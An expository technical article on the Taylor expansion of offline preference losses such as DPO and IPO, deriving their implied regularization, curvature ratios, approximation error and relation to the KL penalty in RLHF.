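# The Taylor expansion of offline preference losses and the regularization implied by their curvature

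## Preference pairs, margin losses and the KL penalty

Offline preference optimization methods train a language model on a fixed collection of judgements about which of two responses is better. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), explicitly penalizes the model for moving away from where it started. The DPO loss has no such term, although its inventors derived it from the penalized objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that the constraint enters implicitly through the reference model. A Taylor expansion of the loss around the start of training makes this more concrete by separating a linear term, which favors the preferred response, from a quadratic term,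 which pulls the model back toward its starting point.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a rater preferred. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* manual page gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred continuation is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". The usual symbols are y_w for the preferred response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser). The formulas below hold for each prompt separately, so the notation omits the prompt.

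A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model at the start of preference training, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The trained policy, π_θ, begins as a copy of it. The log-ratio of a response,

L(y) = log π_θ(y) − log π_ref(y),

is the change in its log-probability since the start, and the margin of a pair,

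ρ = L(y_w) − L(y_l),

is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. At the start of training every log-ratio and every margin is zero. A positive margin does not mean that the preferred response has become likelier. If its log-probability falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 3, the margin is 2. According to Hugging Face, DPO in practice typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected responses rather than by raising preferred ones.

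### The RLHF objective and its solution

RLHF takes a detour through a reward model. Developers sample pairs of responses, raters pick the better one of each pair, and a second network learns to give every response a number, its reward r(y), that accounts for the raters' choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximize

E_{y∼π_θ}[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ, π_ref),

the expected reward of the policy's own responses minus β times a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain why the penalty is there: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

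KL(π_θ, π_ref) is the average of the log-ratio L(y) over responses sampled from the trained policy. Suppose the only possible responses are A and B, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are log 1.6 = 0.470 for A and log 0.4 = −0.916 for B (all logarithms are natural), so the divergence is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. The divergence is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The order of the arguments matters: KL(π_ref, π_θ), which weights the responses by the reference policy, is 0.223. Because the RLHF penalty weights responses by the trained policy, a response that this policy almost never produces adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if its log-ratio has changed a great deal.

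The maximizer has a closed form. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing, over all policies π,

E_{y∼π}[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Now define

π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where the normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Writing the expression in terms of π_r absorbs the reward into the logarithm and leaves KL(π, π_r) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the optimal policy is π_r. In words, it is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled. In the two-response example, a reward gap of 1.386 with β = 1 gives A odds of 4 to 1, hence the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 0.5 the same gap gives odds of 16 to 1. The derivation assumes that π can be any distribution at all, which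 is only approximately true of a neural network.

### From reward differences to margins

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible text. DPO avoids this by running the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Both responses of a pair answer the same prompt and so share the same Z, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

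r(y_w) − r(y_l) = βρ,

with the margin taken at the optimal policy. The product u = βρ is the scaled margin. Rafailov and colleagues read the same identity in the other direction: any policy π_θ defines an implicit reward, βL(y), for which that policy is already optimal.

What makes the cancellation useful is that the standard model of raters' choices also depends on reward differences alone. Under this model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952, a rater prefers y_1 to y_2 with probability

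exp(r(y_1)) / (exp(r(y_1)) + exp(r(y_2))) = σ(r(y_1) − r(y_2)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Developers fit a reward model by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the pairs. Putting βρ in place of the reward difference gives −log σ(βρ), which depends on the policy and the data but on no separate reward model. That is the DPO loss.

The substitution loses no generality. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley–Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among rewards that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), as long as π_ref gives every response nonzero probability.

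The identity can, however, imply very large margins. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, the reward difference is log 4 = 1.386 and the matching margin is 1.386/β. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the margin is 13.9, so the odds of A over B have to grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, relative to the reference policy.

### A family of losses

The logistic function came from the Bradley–Terry model, but the step from reward differences to margins did not need it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), treat reward learning as binary classification. A reward model either ranks a pair correctly or does not, and statisticians have long replaced the count of such errors with smoother functions that are easier to minimize. Any function f of this kind yields an offline loss

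E_{(y_w, y_l)∼μ}[f(βρ)],

where μ is the data distribution, from which the compared responses came. Tang and colleagues require that f'(0) < 0, so that raising the margin lowers the loss at the start of training. They list six examples:

| Loss | f(u), with u = βρ | Offline method | Use in classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−u)) | DPO | logistic regression |
| Squared | (u − 1)² | IPO | least squares |
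| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | SLiC | support vector machines |
| Exponential | exp(−u) | none before GPO | AdaBoost |
| Truncated quadratic | (max(0, 1 − u))² | none before GPO | smooth relative of the hinge |
| Savage | 1/(1 + exp(u))² | none before GPO | boosting with outliers |

The Savage loss is not convex everywhere, although Tang and colleagues present all six losses as convex. Its second derivative is negative for u < −log 2, where the policy ranks a pair wrongly by more than about 0.69. The loss is convex around u = 0, which is enough for an expansion there.

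The name SLiC (Sequence Likelihood Calibration) covers two losses. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) applies the hinge to log π_θ(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l), without a reference policy, and adds a separate cross-entropy term on target answers to keep the model near its starting point. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2023) puts the reference policy inside the hinge and drops the cross-entropy term, because it did not significantly improve the results. The hinge loss in the table is this later version.

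### One β, several conventions

Throughout, β is the coefficient that multiplies the margin in the loss and the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. A larger β regularizes the policy more strongly towards the reference policy. Conventions differ, so the same value of β can mean quite different things in different papers.

The conversion that matters most is the one for IPO (Identity Preference Optimization). Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, call their coefficient τ and minimize the average of (ρ − 1/(2τ))², so that every pair has the same target margin, 1/(2τ). Since

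(ρ − 1/(2τ))² = (2τρ − 1)² / (4τ²),

this is the squared loss of the table with β = 2τ. The factor in front leaves the minimizer where it is but changes the size of the gradient, 25-fold at τ = 0.1.

Azar and colleagues start from an objective that multiplies the KL divergence by τ rather than 2τ because their reward is on a different scale. Their reward is the probability that a response beats a random draw from μ. The reward that minimizes the average of (r(y_w) − r(y_l) − 1)² is twice that probability, plus a constant. Doubling both the reward and the KL coefficient leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the two objectives have the same optimal policy.

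Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, use β for the inverse quantity. Their KL weight is 1/β and their target margin is β/2, so their β = 10 corresponds to τ = 0.1, or β = 0.2 in the convention above. Liu and colleagues use two coefficients instead of one. In their experiments, γ = 0.05 multiplies the margin, while β = 0.5 sets how strongly the reward influences which responses they sample. In Hugging Face's library, the `beta` setting is τ under the IPO loss and the reciprocal of the target margin under the hinge loss. Its default of 0.1 therefore gives a target margin of 5 under IPO and 10 under hinge.

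### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy when the responses come from the policy currently being trained, and off-policy otherwise. The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF samples new responses from the current policy throughout training. A fixed dataset is off-policy from the first update onward, even if developers sample every response from π_ref, as the basic DPO recipe prescribes.

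The data are often off-policy from the start. Rafailov and colleagues wanted DPO to work with existing public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use it as π_ref, to narrow the gap between π_ref and μ. Zhao and colleagues trained on 64,000 human preferences between summaries written by several other models. Their model's summaries kept getting longer throughout this training, whereas training on pairs sampled from their own fine-tuned model converged. They suspected that the other models' outputs caused the growth, but did not test this separately. Their loss also had no reference policy in the margin.

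Other schemes lie in between. Liu and colleagues use rejection sampling to draw pairs from an estimate of the optimal policy. Chen and colleagues analyse training in rounds, where the policy from one round supplies part of the data for the next, so μ mixes on-policy and off-policy responses.

### What the equivalence theorem covers

The argument for replacing RLHF with offline losses rests on an equivalence that Tang and colleagues state for the whole family of losses. The policy that globally minimizes E[f(βρ)] is the optimal policy of the RLHF objective for the reward that globally minimizes E[f(r(y_w) − r(y_l))], with the same f and data. The proof is a change of variables. Every reward equals β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for some policy π, and the constant cancels in the difference, so the two minimizations are the same problem.

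This holds even if raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues had already shown this for DPO, provided a minimizing reward exists, which excludes cases where the loss keeps falling as some reward goes to infinity. However, the reward depends on f. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the logistic loss recovers the raters' true reward up to a constant, whereas the squared loss recovers the chance that a response beats a random one from μ. DPO and IPO can therefore end at different policies, each optimal under a KL penalty.

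The theorem concerns only global minimizers. A training run starts at π_ref, with every margin at zero, and ends after a limited number of gradient steps on the pairs in the dataset. The theorem does not imply that the KL divergence stays small during the run, or that stopping early gives the balance between reward and divergence that the RLHF objective describes. Training does not measure the divergence either, since that would require samples from π_θ. Tang and colleagues warn that arguments from global minimization may not hold in practice, and they analyse the neighbourhood of zero margin, the one region every run passes through. There the first two derivatives of f largely determine how the loss acts on the policy.

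## Expanding a margin loss around zero margin

A second-order Taylor expansion replaces a function near a chosen point with the parabola that has the same value, slope and curvature there. For a margin loss the natural point is u = 0, where every training run starts. For a single pair,

f(u) = f(0) + f'(0)u + ½f''(0)u² + R(u),

where the remainder R(u) shrinks faster than u² as u approaches zero. Tang and colleagues put in u = βρ, drop the remainder and average over the dataset, which gives

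E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) + f'(0)β E[ρ] + (f''(0)β²/2) E[ρ²].

They label the linear term "preference optimization" and the quadratic term "offline regularization". The slope f'(0) is negative and the curvature f''(0) is positive for most losses in the family, so the two terms work against each other once margins become positive. The curvature ratio,

κ = f''(0) / |f'(0)|,

measures the strength of the quadratic term relative to the linear one.

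Strictly, the approximation requires the product βρ to be small, although Tang and colleagues describe it as valid when ρ is small. With β = 0.01, a margin of ρ = 50 gives βρ = 0.5, whereas with β = 10, a margin of ρ = 0.1 gives βρ = 1.

The expansion is in the margin ρ, not in the model's parameters. The margin is a complicated function of the network's weights, so even the term linear in ρ can curve the loss in weight space. The expansion therefore describes what the loss rewards and penalizes, but not the path gradient descent takes through the weights.

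### What each term does

The constant f(0) does not affect training, but it is useful for checking the setup. For DPO it is log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the loss should equal this value before the first update, whatever the data. A different value usually means that the trained and reference models do not match.

The linear term, written out, is

f'(0)β (E[L(y_w)] − E[L(y_l)]).

The reference log-probabilities inside L are constants, so lowering this term means raising the average of log π_θ(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l), which makes the policy favor the preferred responses more strongly over the rejected ones. Nothing in the term keeps the policy near π_ref. On its own the term has no minimum, because a policy could lower it indefinitely by driving the probability of the rejected responses towards zero.

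The quadratic term is f''(0)β² times the squared-margin penalty, ½E[ρ²]. When f''(0) > 0, this term is nonnegative and equals zero only if the margin is zero on every pair in the data. The reference policy, where training starts, meets this condition, so the term favors staying there.

Tang and colleagues claim further that a zero penalty makes the two policies agree on every response that μ can produce. This holds if the comparisons link all possible responses to one another, because all the log-ratios must then be equal, and since both sets of probabilities sum to one, their common value must be zero. Without those links, every margin can be zero while the policies differ. Suppose there are three possible responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the dataset only compares the first two. A policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 halves the probabilities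 of both compared responses, so their log-ratios are equal and every margin in the data is zero.

The raters' choices affect the linear term alone. Take two responses A and B, let d = L(A) − L(B), and suppose raters prefer A with probability p. The pair then appears with margin d in a share p of cases and with margin −d in the rest. The average margin is (2p − 1)d, but the average squared margin is d² whatever p is. If raters are evenly split, the linear term vanishes and only the pull towards the reference remains. Otherwise, if the policy could set d freely, the expanded loss would be smallest at

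d = (2p − 1)/(κβ).

For DPO with β = 0.1 and an 80% preference, this gives 12, while the exact answer from the Bradley–Terry model is 13.9. For a 60% preference, it gives 4, compared with 4.05. The expansion approximates even the end point of DPO quite well when raters disagree a lot.

How the two terms share the work during training is easiest to see in the slope of the expanded loss for one pair. Its derivative with respect to ρ is

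−|f'(0)|β (1 − κβρ).

The 1 comes from the linear term and κβρ from the quadratic term. At the start of training ρ = 0, so the first update contains no regularization and β affects only its size. The quadratic term's contribution then grows in proportion to the margin. Under DPO, it offsets 5% of the linear term's contribution at u = 0.1 and 25% at u = 0.5. The two contributions cancel at u = 1/κ.

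### Completing the square

A parabola with a minimum is a shifted and stretched square, so the expanded loss must be some version of the squared loss that IPO uses. For a single pair, provided f''(0) > 0,

f(0) + f'(0)u + ½f''(0)u² = C + A(κu − 1)²,

with A = f'(0)²/(2f''(0)) and C = f(0) − A. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms it: the squared part gives Aκ²u² = ½f''(0)u², the cross term gives −2Aκu = −|f'(0)|u = f'(0)u, and the constants add up to f(0). Putting in u = βρ and averaging over the dataset gives

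E[f(βρ)] ≈ C + A · E[(κβρ − 1)²].

Apart from the constants A and C, this is the IPO loss with coefficient κβ in place of β. Every smooth member of the family with positive curvature at zero therefore approximates the IPO loss near zero margin, with target margin 1/(κβ).

The appendix where Tang and colleagues derive this result contains a misprint. Its middle line puts the expectation inside the square, as (κβE[ρ] − 1)², although its last line is correct. The two expressions differ by κ²β² times the variance of the margins, which can be large. Suppose κβ = 0.1, so that the target margin is 10, and the data contain two pairs with margins of 30 and −10. The average margin is 10, so the misprinted expression is zero, its minimum, even though the policy ranks one pair wrongly and gives the other three times the target margin. The correct expression penalizes each pair separately, so large margins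 in opposite directions do not cancel, and it equals the average of (3 − 1)² and (−1 − 1)², which is 4.

For DPO, f(0) = log 2, f'(0) = −1/2 and f''(0) = 1/4. This gives κ = 1/2 and A = 1/2, so

E[log(1 + exp(−βρ))] ≈ log 2 − ½ + ½E[(βρ/2 − 1)²].

In the IPO paper's convention, where the target margin is 1/(2τ), the match is τ = β/4. Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) reach the same value in *Preference Goal Tuning*. Their method steers a Minecraft agent by freezing it and using preferences between its recorded attempts to adjust the vector that encodes its goal. Their loss has the same form as DPO's, with sequences of actions in place of responses, so their derivation of the match applies to preference learning in general.

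Early in training, DPO with β = 0.1 behaves like IPO with τ = 0.025 and a target margin of 20. Hugging Face's `beta` setting means τ under the IPO loss. Someone who switches from DPO to IPO and leaves `beta` at 0.1 therefore makes the quadratic term four times as strong relative to the linear one. To match IPO's early behavior at τ = 0.1, DPO would need β = 0.4.

The factor A only scales the gradients. It is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss in the form (u − 1)², so at matched coefficients plain gradient descent would move half as fast under DPO as under the squared loss. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, cancel most of this difference.

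### The curvature ratio of the six losses

The derivatives at zero are easy to compute for each loss in the family. The last column gives the first term that the quadratic approximation omits.

| Loss | f'(0) | f''(0) | κ | Matching τ in IPO | First omitted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | β/4 | −u⁴/192 |
| Squared (IPO) | −2 | 2 | 1 | β/2 | none |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | β/2 | none for u ≤ 1 |
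| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | β/2 | −u³/6 |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | β/4 | u³/48 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | −1 | 0 | 0 | no match | none for u ≤ 1 |

At equal β, then, the logistic and Savage losses regularize half as strongly near zero as the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses.

Unlike the other losses, the hinge loss has no quadratic term in its expansion around zero. Tang and colleagues remark that the expansion does not work naturally for this loss because it is not smooth, but the kink is at u = 1, not at zero. Around zero the loss is the straight line 1 − u, so the expansion is exact up to the kink, but completing the square would require dividing by zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scaled margin is −1 until the margin reaches 1, and zero after that. Any regularization comes from this abrupt change, which the derivatives at zero do not capture.

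The truncated quadratic equals the squared loss up to u = 1 and is zero beyond that. Its expansion around zero is therefore exact except for pairs that overshoot the target margin of 1.

The Savage loss is deliberately non-convex below u = −log 2, which does not affect its κ. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), gave up convexity so that the loss would level off for badly misclassified examples, which are often outliers. A preference pair that the policy ranks very wrongly, perhaps because the rater made a mistake, therefore has little influence on training.

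Why do the values of κ fall into groups? A relation in Buzas (2023), in *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression*, explains it. Suppose a classifier assigns a score v to a case that is positive with probability p. The score that minimizes the expected loss satisfies

f'(−v)/f'(v) = p/(1 − p).

Each differentiable loss thus implies a rule for turning scores into probabilities. Expanding both sides around v = 0 shows that the implied probability is 1/2 at v = 0 and has slope κ/2 there. For the logistic loss the rule is p = σ(v), whose slope at zero is 1/4, so κ = 1/2. The Savage loss has the same rule and therefore the same κ. The exponential loss gives p = σ(2v) and the squared loss gives p = (1 + v)/2, both with slope 1/2 at zero and hence κ = 1. With a larger κ, a smaller scaled margin is enough to express a given preference.

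The ranking in the table depends partly on how each loss is written. Multiplying a loss by a constant scales both derivatives equally and leaves κ unchanged, but replacing f(u) by f(cu) multiplies f'(0) by c and f''(0) by c², and therefore κ by c. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos originally wrote the Savage loss with exp(2v), which gives κ = 1, where Tang and colleagues use exp(u). Buzas writes the exponential loss as exp(−v/2), which gives κ = 1/2, the same as the logistic loss. Only the product κβ is meaningful by itself. A suitable β can give it any positive value under any of the five losses with κ > 0, but the losses will still differ in their higher-order terms.

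### How large the error is for DPO

The logistic loss has an exact form that makes its error easy to study:

log(1 + exp(−u)) = log 2 − u/2 + log cosh(u/2).

The linear term is exactly the one in the expansion. Everything else sits in the last term, which takes the same value for u and −u and so does not depend on which response the rater preferred. Its series is

log cosh(u/2) = u²/8 − u⁴/192 + u⁶/2880 − …

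and contains no odd powers. This is why the first omitted term is of fourth order, one order better than for the exponential loss. It also means that DPO's own regularizer, without any approximation, is the average of log cosh(βρ/2), for which the squared-margin penalty is a stand-in at small margins. At large margins log cosh(u/2) grows only like |u|/2.

Zhao, Lian and colleagues bound the remainder for every u. The third derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/4 in absolute value, so Taylor's theorem gives |R(u)| ≤ |u|³/24, or β³|ρ|³/24 in terms of the margin. This bound is valid but loose. The third derivative is zero at u = 0 and the fourth never exceeds 1/8 in absolute value, so applying the theorem at the next order gives |R(u)| ≤ u⁴/192, which is tighter whenever |u| < 8. The remainder is never positive, so the parabola lies on or above the true loss.

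| u | Margin at β = 0.1 | Exact loss | Quadratic | Exact slope | Quadratic slope | Bound of u³/24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.4741 | 0.4744 | −0.378 | −0.375 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.318 | −0.269 | −0.250 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.193 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.693 | −0.018 | +0.500 | 2.667 |

The parabola approximates the true loss very well up to u = 1. At u = 2 it is about 50% larger than the true loss, and at u = 4 it returns to its starting value of 0.693, while the true loss has almost vanished. The slopes matter more than the values because training follows the slope. At u = 1 the parabola's slope is 7% too shallow. At u = 2 the parabola reaches its minimum, where IPO would stop, but DPO's slope is still about a quarter of its initial size. Beyond that point the parabola's slope has the wrong sign, so following it would shrink the margin,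 while DPO keeps enlarging it.

This limits the meaning of τ = β/4. The two methods start out alike because their value, slope and curvature match at zero. But the match assigns DPO a target margin of 2/β, which is already at the edge of the region where the parabola approximates the loss well. DPO has no target margin for a pair on which the raters always agree.

The Taylor series of the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−u)) converges for |u| < π and diverges for |u| > π, because the function has singularities at u = ±iπ, where 1 + exp(−u) = 0. For β = 0.1, the limit is a margin of 31.4. Beyond that, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse. The radius of convergence doesn't indicate how accurate the quadratic is. The series for exp(−u) converges everywhere, but its quadratic gives 0.5 at u = 1, where the true value is 0.368. This error is much larger than that of the logistic quadratic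 at the same point.

Scaled margins of 1 or 2 are not unusual, because margins add up over all of a response's tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If two responses have 100 tokens each, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred one by an average of 0.05 per token and lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount, each token's probability changes by only about 5% on average, but the margin is 10, so u = 1 at β = 0.1.

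Averages over a dataset can hide this. If 99 pairs have u = 0.5 and one has u = 4, the average error of the quadratic is 0.007, but the single pair accounts for about 95% of it. A small average margin therefore does not guarantee that the expansion describes the loss well, because the error depends mostly on the tail of the margin distribution.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The expansion had a history in classification before anyone applied it to language models. When Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos introduced the Savage loss, they pointed out that it closely resembles least squares at small margins. In their notation, expanding 1/(1 + exp(2v))² to second order around zero gives exactly ¼(1 − v)², a quarter of the squared loss. The Savage loss is therefore locally equivalent to IPO, which was introduced fifteen years later.

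Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2015), in *A View of Margin Losses as Regularizers of Probability Estimates*, then made the expansion a general tool. They wanted to explain why boosting algorithms, which combine many weak classifiers into a strong one, often generalize well without any explicit penalty on their parameters, and they argued that the loss is part of the reason. They needed to measure how wide a margin each loss enforces, but the logistic and exponential losses reach zero only at infinity, so they have no obvious point at which to measure it. They therefore fitted a parabola to the loss at zero and defined the "loss margin" as the location of the parabola's minimum, −f'(0)/f''(0), which equals 1/κ. The loss margin is 2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the exponential loss.

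The loss margin is related to regularization through the rule that turns scores into probabilities. An error in the score becomes an error in the probability, multiplied by the slope of that rule. A smaller slope produces a smaller error in the probability, so the regularization strength of a loss is defined as one over the slope. For a broad class of losses, the strength at zero is twice the loss margin, or 2/κ, which is 4 for the logistic loss and 2 for the exponential loss.

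Tang and colleagues, who cite the 2015 paper as an interesting parallel, take a large κ to mean strong regularization, whereas under the 2015 definition it means weak regularization. Both readings follow from the same slope, κ/2, but classification regularizes the estimated probability toward 1/2, while preference optimization regularizes the policy toward the reference. A small slope keeps the probability near 1/2 for a given score. It also means that the policy needs a larger margin to express a given preference, so it has to move further from the reference. The logistic loss is therefore the stronger regularizer of probabilities and, at equal β, the weaker regularizer of policies. The arithmetic is the same in both fields, but the 2015 results on generalization do not automatically support the claim about policies.

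Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2015) also split each loss into two functions. One links scores to probabilities and fixes the regularization strength, and the other governs how the loss treats outliers. They also considered stretching a loss horizontally, but regarded the result as not fundamentally different from the original, since rescaling the classifier's inputs would have the same effect. In DPO and its relatives, β is exactly such a stretch.

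Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, approached the relation between DPO and IPO from another side in a 2023 note on noisy preferences. The note's conservative version of DPO, which *C2-DPO* (2025) lists next to IPO among the successors of DPO, assumes that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. The loss for a pair becomes

(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−u)) + ε log(1 + exp(u)).

In the expansion, the assumed noise leaves the curvature at 1/4 and shrinks the slope to −(1 − 2ε)/2, so κ rises from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − 2ε)). The regularization is relatively stronger because the linear term that favors the preferred response is weaker. More importantly, the exact loss now has a minimum, at u = log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.4, the exact minimum is at 0.405 and the parabola's is at 0.4; with ε = 0.1, they are at 2.20 and 1.6. Like IPO, and unlike plain DPO, the smoothed loss gives every pair a finite target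 margin even if the raters never disagree.

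## How the squared-margin penalty relates to KL divergence

The quadratic term of the expansion penalizes squared margins on the pairs in the dataset, while RLHF penalizes KL(π_θ, π_ref), an average of unsquared log-ratios over the trained policy's own responses. If the two responses in each pair are sampled independently from π_ref, the KL divergence of a policy close to π_ref is about a quarter of the average squared margin. If they are sampled independently from π_θ, the gradient of a quarter of the squared margin averages exactly to the gradient of the KL divergence, however far the policy is from π_ref. Neither relation is guaranteed for a fixed dataset from some other source.

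### Squared margins as a variance

Let y_1 and y_2 be independent draws from μ, and write L_1 and L_2 for their log-ratios. The rater's choice determines the sign of the margin but not its square, so

E[ρ²] = E[(L_1 − L_2)²] = 2E[L²] − 2E[L]² = 2 Var_μ(L).

The squared-margin penalty ½E[ρ²] is therefore the variance of the log-ratio under the data distribution, as Tang and colleagues note in their appendix.

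The identity requires the two responses to be drawn independently, so it fails when developers sample several responses and pair the best with the worst, as they often do. Independent draws can also produce the same response twice. With two equally likely responses A and B, half of all independent pairs are identical and have zero margin, so a dataset that leaves them out has twice the average squared margin. Identical pairs are rare among long texts, but they affect the constants in small examples, and the two-response examples below include them.

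### Near the reference

Let w(y) = π_θ(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(L(y)) be the probability ratio. The KL divergence is an average over π_θ, but multiplying by w turns it into an average over π_ref:

KL(π_θ, π_ref) = E_{π_ref}[w log w].

Around w = 1,

w log w = (w − 1) + ½(w − 1)² + terms of third order.

The ratio w averages to 1 under π_ref because the probabilities of π_θ sum to one, so the first term vanishes on average. That leaves half the variance of w. Since w − 1 ≈ L for small L, the variance of w is approximately the variance of L, and for pairs drawn from π_ref

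KL(π_θ, π_ref) ≈ ½ Var(L) = ¼E[ρ²].

Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization*, prove that a whole class of divergences reduces to a multiple of the variance of w near the reference. In reinforcement learning, they use this result to replace the usual hard limit on probability ratios with a penalty on their variance. KL(π_θ, π_ref) and KL(π_ref, π_θ) both reduce to half the variance, the Hellinger divergence to a quarter and the Jensen–Shannon divergence to an eighth. Near the reference, the squared-margin penalty therefore resembles the other divergences as well as it resembles KL, up to a constant.

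The two directions of KL divergence first differ at third order. To that order, KL(π_θ, π_ref) equals half the variance of L plus 1/3 of its third central moment, while KL(π_ref, π_θ) has a coefficient of 1/6 instead of 1/3. In the earlier example, where training moves two equally likely responses to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratios differ by 1.386. Half the variance is 0.240, while KL(π_θ, π_ref) is 0.193 and KL(π_ref, π_θ) is 0.223. If the log-ratios differ by only 0.5, half the variance is 0.0313 and KL(π_θ, π_ref) is 0.0303.

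### On-policy pairs

The second relation concerns gradients and involves no approximation. Write g(y) = ∇log π_θ(y) for the gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. The KL divergence depends on the parameters both through the probabilities that weight the responses and through the log-ratios themselves. Differentiating both gives

∇KL(π_θ, π_ref) = E_{π_θ}[L g] + E_{π_θ}[g],

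and the last term is zero, because E_{π_θ}[g] is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always one.

Now draw y_1 and y_2 independently from π_θ and differentiate a quarter of the squared margin, treating the two responses as given:

∇(ρ²/4) = ½(L_1 − L_2)(g_1 − g_2).

Multiplying out gives four products. L_1g_1 and L_2g_2 each average to ∇KL. The cross products L_1g_2 and L_2g_1 average to E[L]E[g] because the draws are independent, and E[g] = 0. What remains is ½(∇KL + ∇KL), so

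E[∇(ρ²/4)] = ∇KL(π_θ, π_ref).

The two-response example confirms this. Let the single parameter d be the difference between the log-ratios of A and B, and let a be the probability of A. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to d is a(1 − a)d, or 0.16 × 1.386 = 0.222. Two independent draws from the policy contain both responses with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. On those pairs the derivative of d²/4 is d/2 = 0.693, so the average over all pairs is 0.32 × 0.693 = 0.222, the same as for the KL divergence.

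The identity holds only if the responses are treated as fixed during differentiation. An average over π_θ also changes because the sampling probabilities change, and the identity leaves that part out. Differentiating the whole average, ½a(1 − a)d², gives 0.130 instead. This derivative turns negative beyond d ≈ 2.4, so minimizing the whole average there would push the policy further from the reference. Automatic differentiation of a DPO or IPO loss avoids the problem because it treats the responses as data.

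The identity also does not imply that the penalty and the KL divergence have similar values. At d = 10 their gradients agree exactly, but the average of ρ²/4 over on-policy pairs is about 0.002, while the KL divergence is 0.69. The average is small because the policy almost always produces A, so almost every pair has zero margin.

### A factor of two in the GPO paper

Tang and colleagues state the gradient identity with ½ρ² where the derivation above gives ¼ρ², so their version is too large by a factor of two. The error is in the appendix, where they differentiate ½ρ² but keep the factor ½ in front. The correct gradient is ρ∇ρ, whose average is 2∇KL.

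Two other lines of the same appendix together give the right constant, ¼. In one, ½E[ρ²] is the variance of the log-ratio. The other cites an earlier theorem that relates the KL gradient to this variance, where the loss is half the variance, or ¼E[ρ²]. The published equation would be correct if ρ were the log-ratio of a single response, and the equation's expectation is over a single response.

The error does not affect the qualitative argument of Tang and colleagues, which depends only on the two gradients being proportional. It matters when using β to calculate the strength of the implied KL penalty.

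### The same penalty in other fields

Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) proved the earlier theorem in *VarGrad*, a paper on variational inference, which fits a tractable distribution q to an intractable one, p, by minimizing KL(q, p). They define the log-variance loss as half the variance of log(q/p) under an arbitrary sampling distribution. They prove that its gradient equals the KL gradient if the sampling distribution is set to q after differentiating, and warn that the result fails if it is set to q before.

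With S samples, their estimate of the loss is

(1/(2(S − 1))) Σ_i (L_i − L̄)²,

where L̄ is the sample mean. For S = 2 this is exactly ρ²/4. A preference pair without its label is thus a two-sample version of their estimator. The parallel extends to the reason for using differences at all. Richter and colleagues cannot compute the normalizing constant of p, but a constant has no variance and drops out of their loss, just as Z drops out of the margin in DPO.

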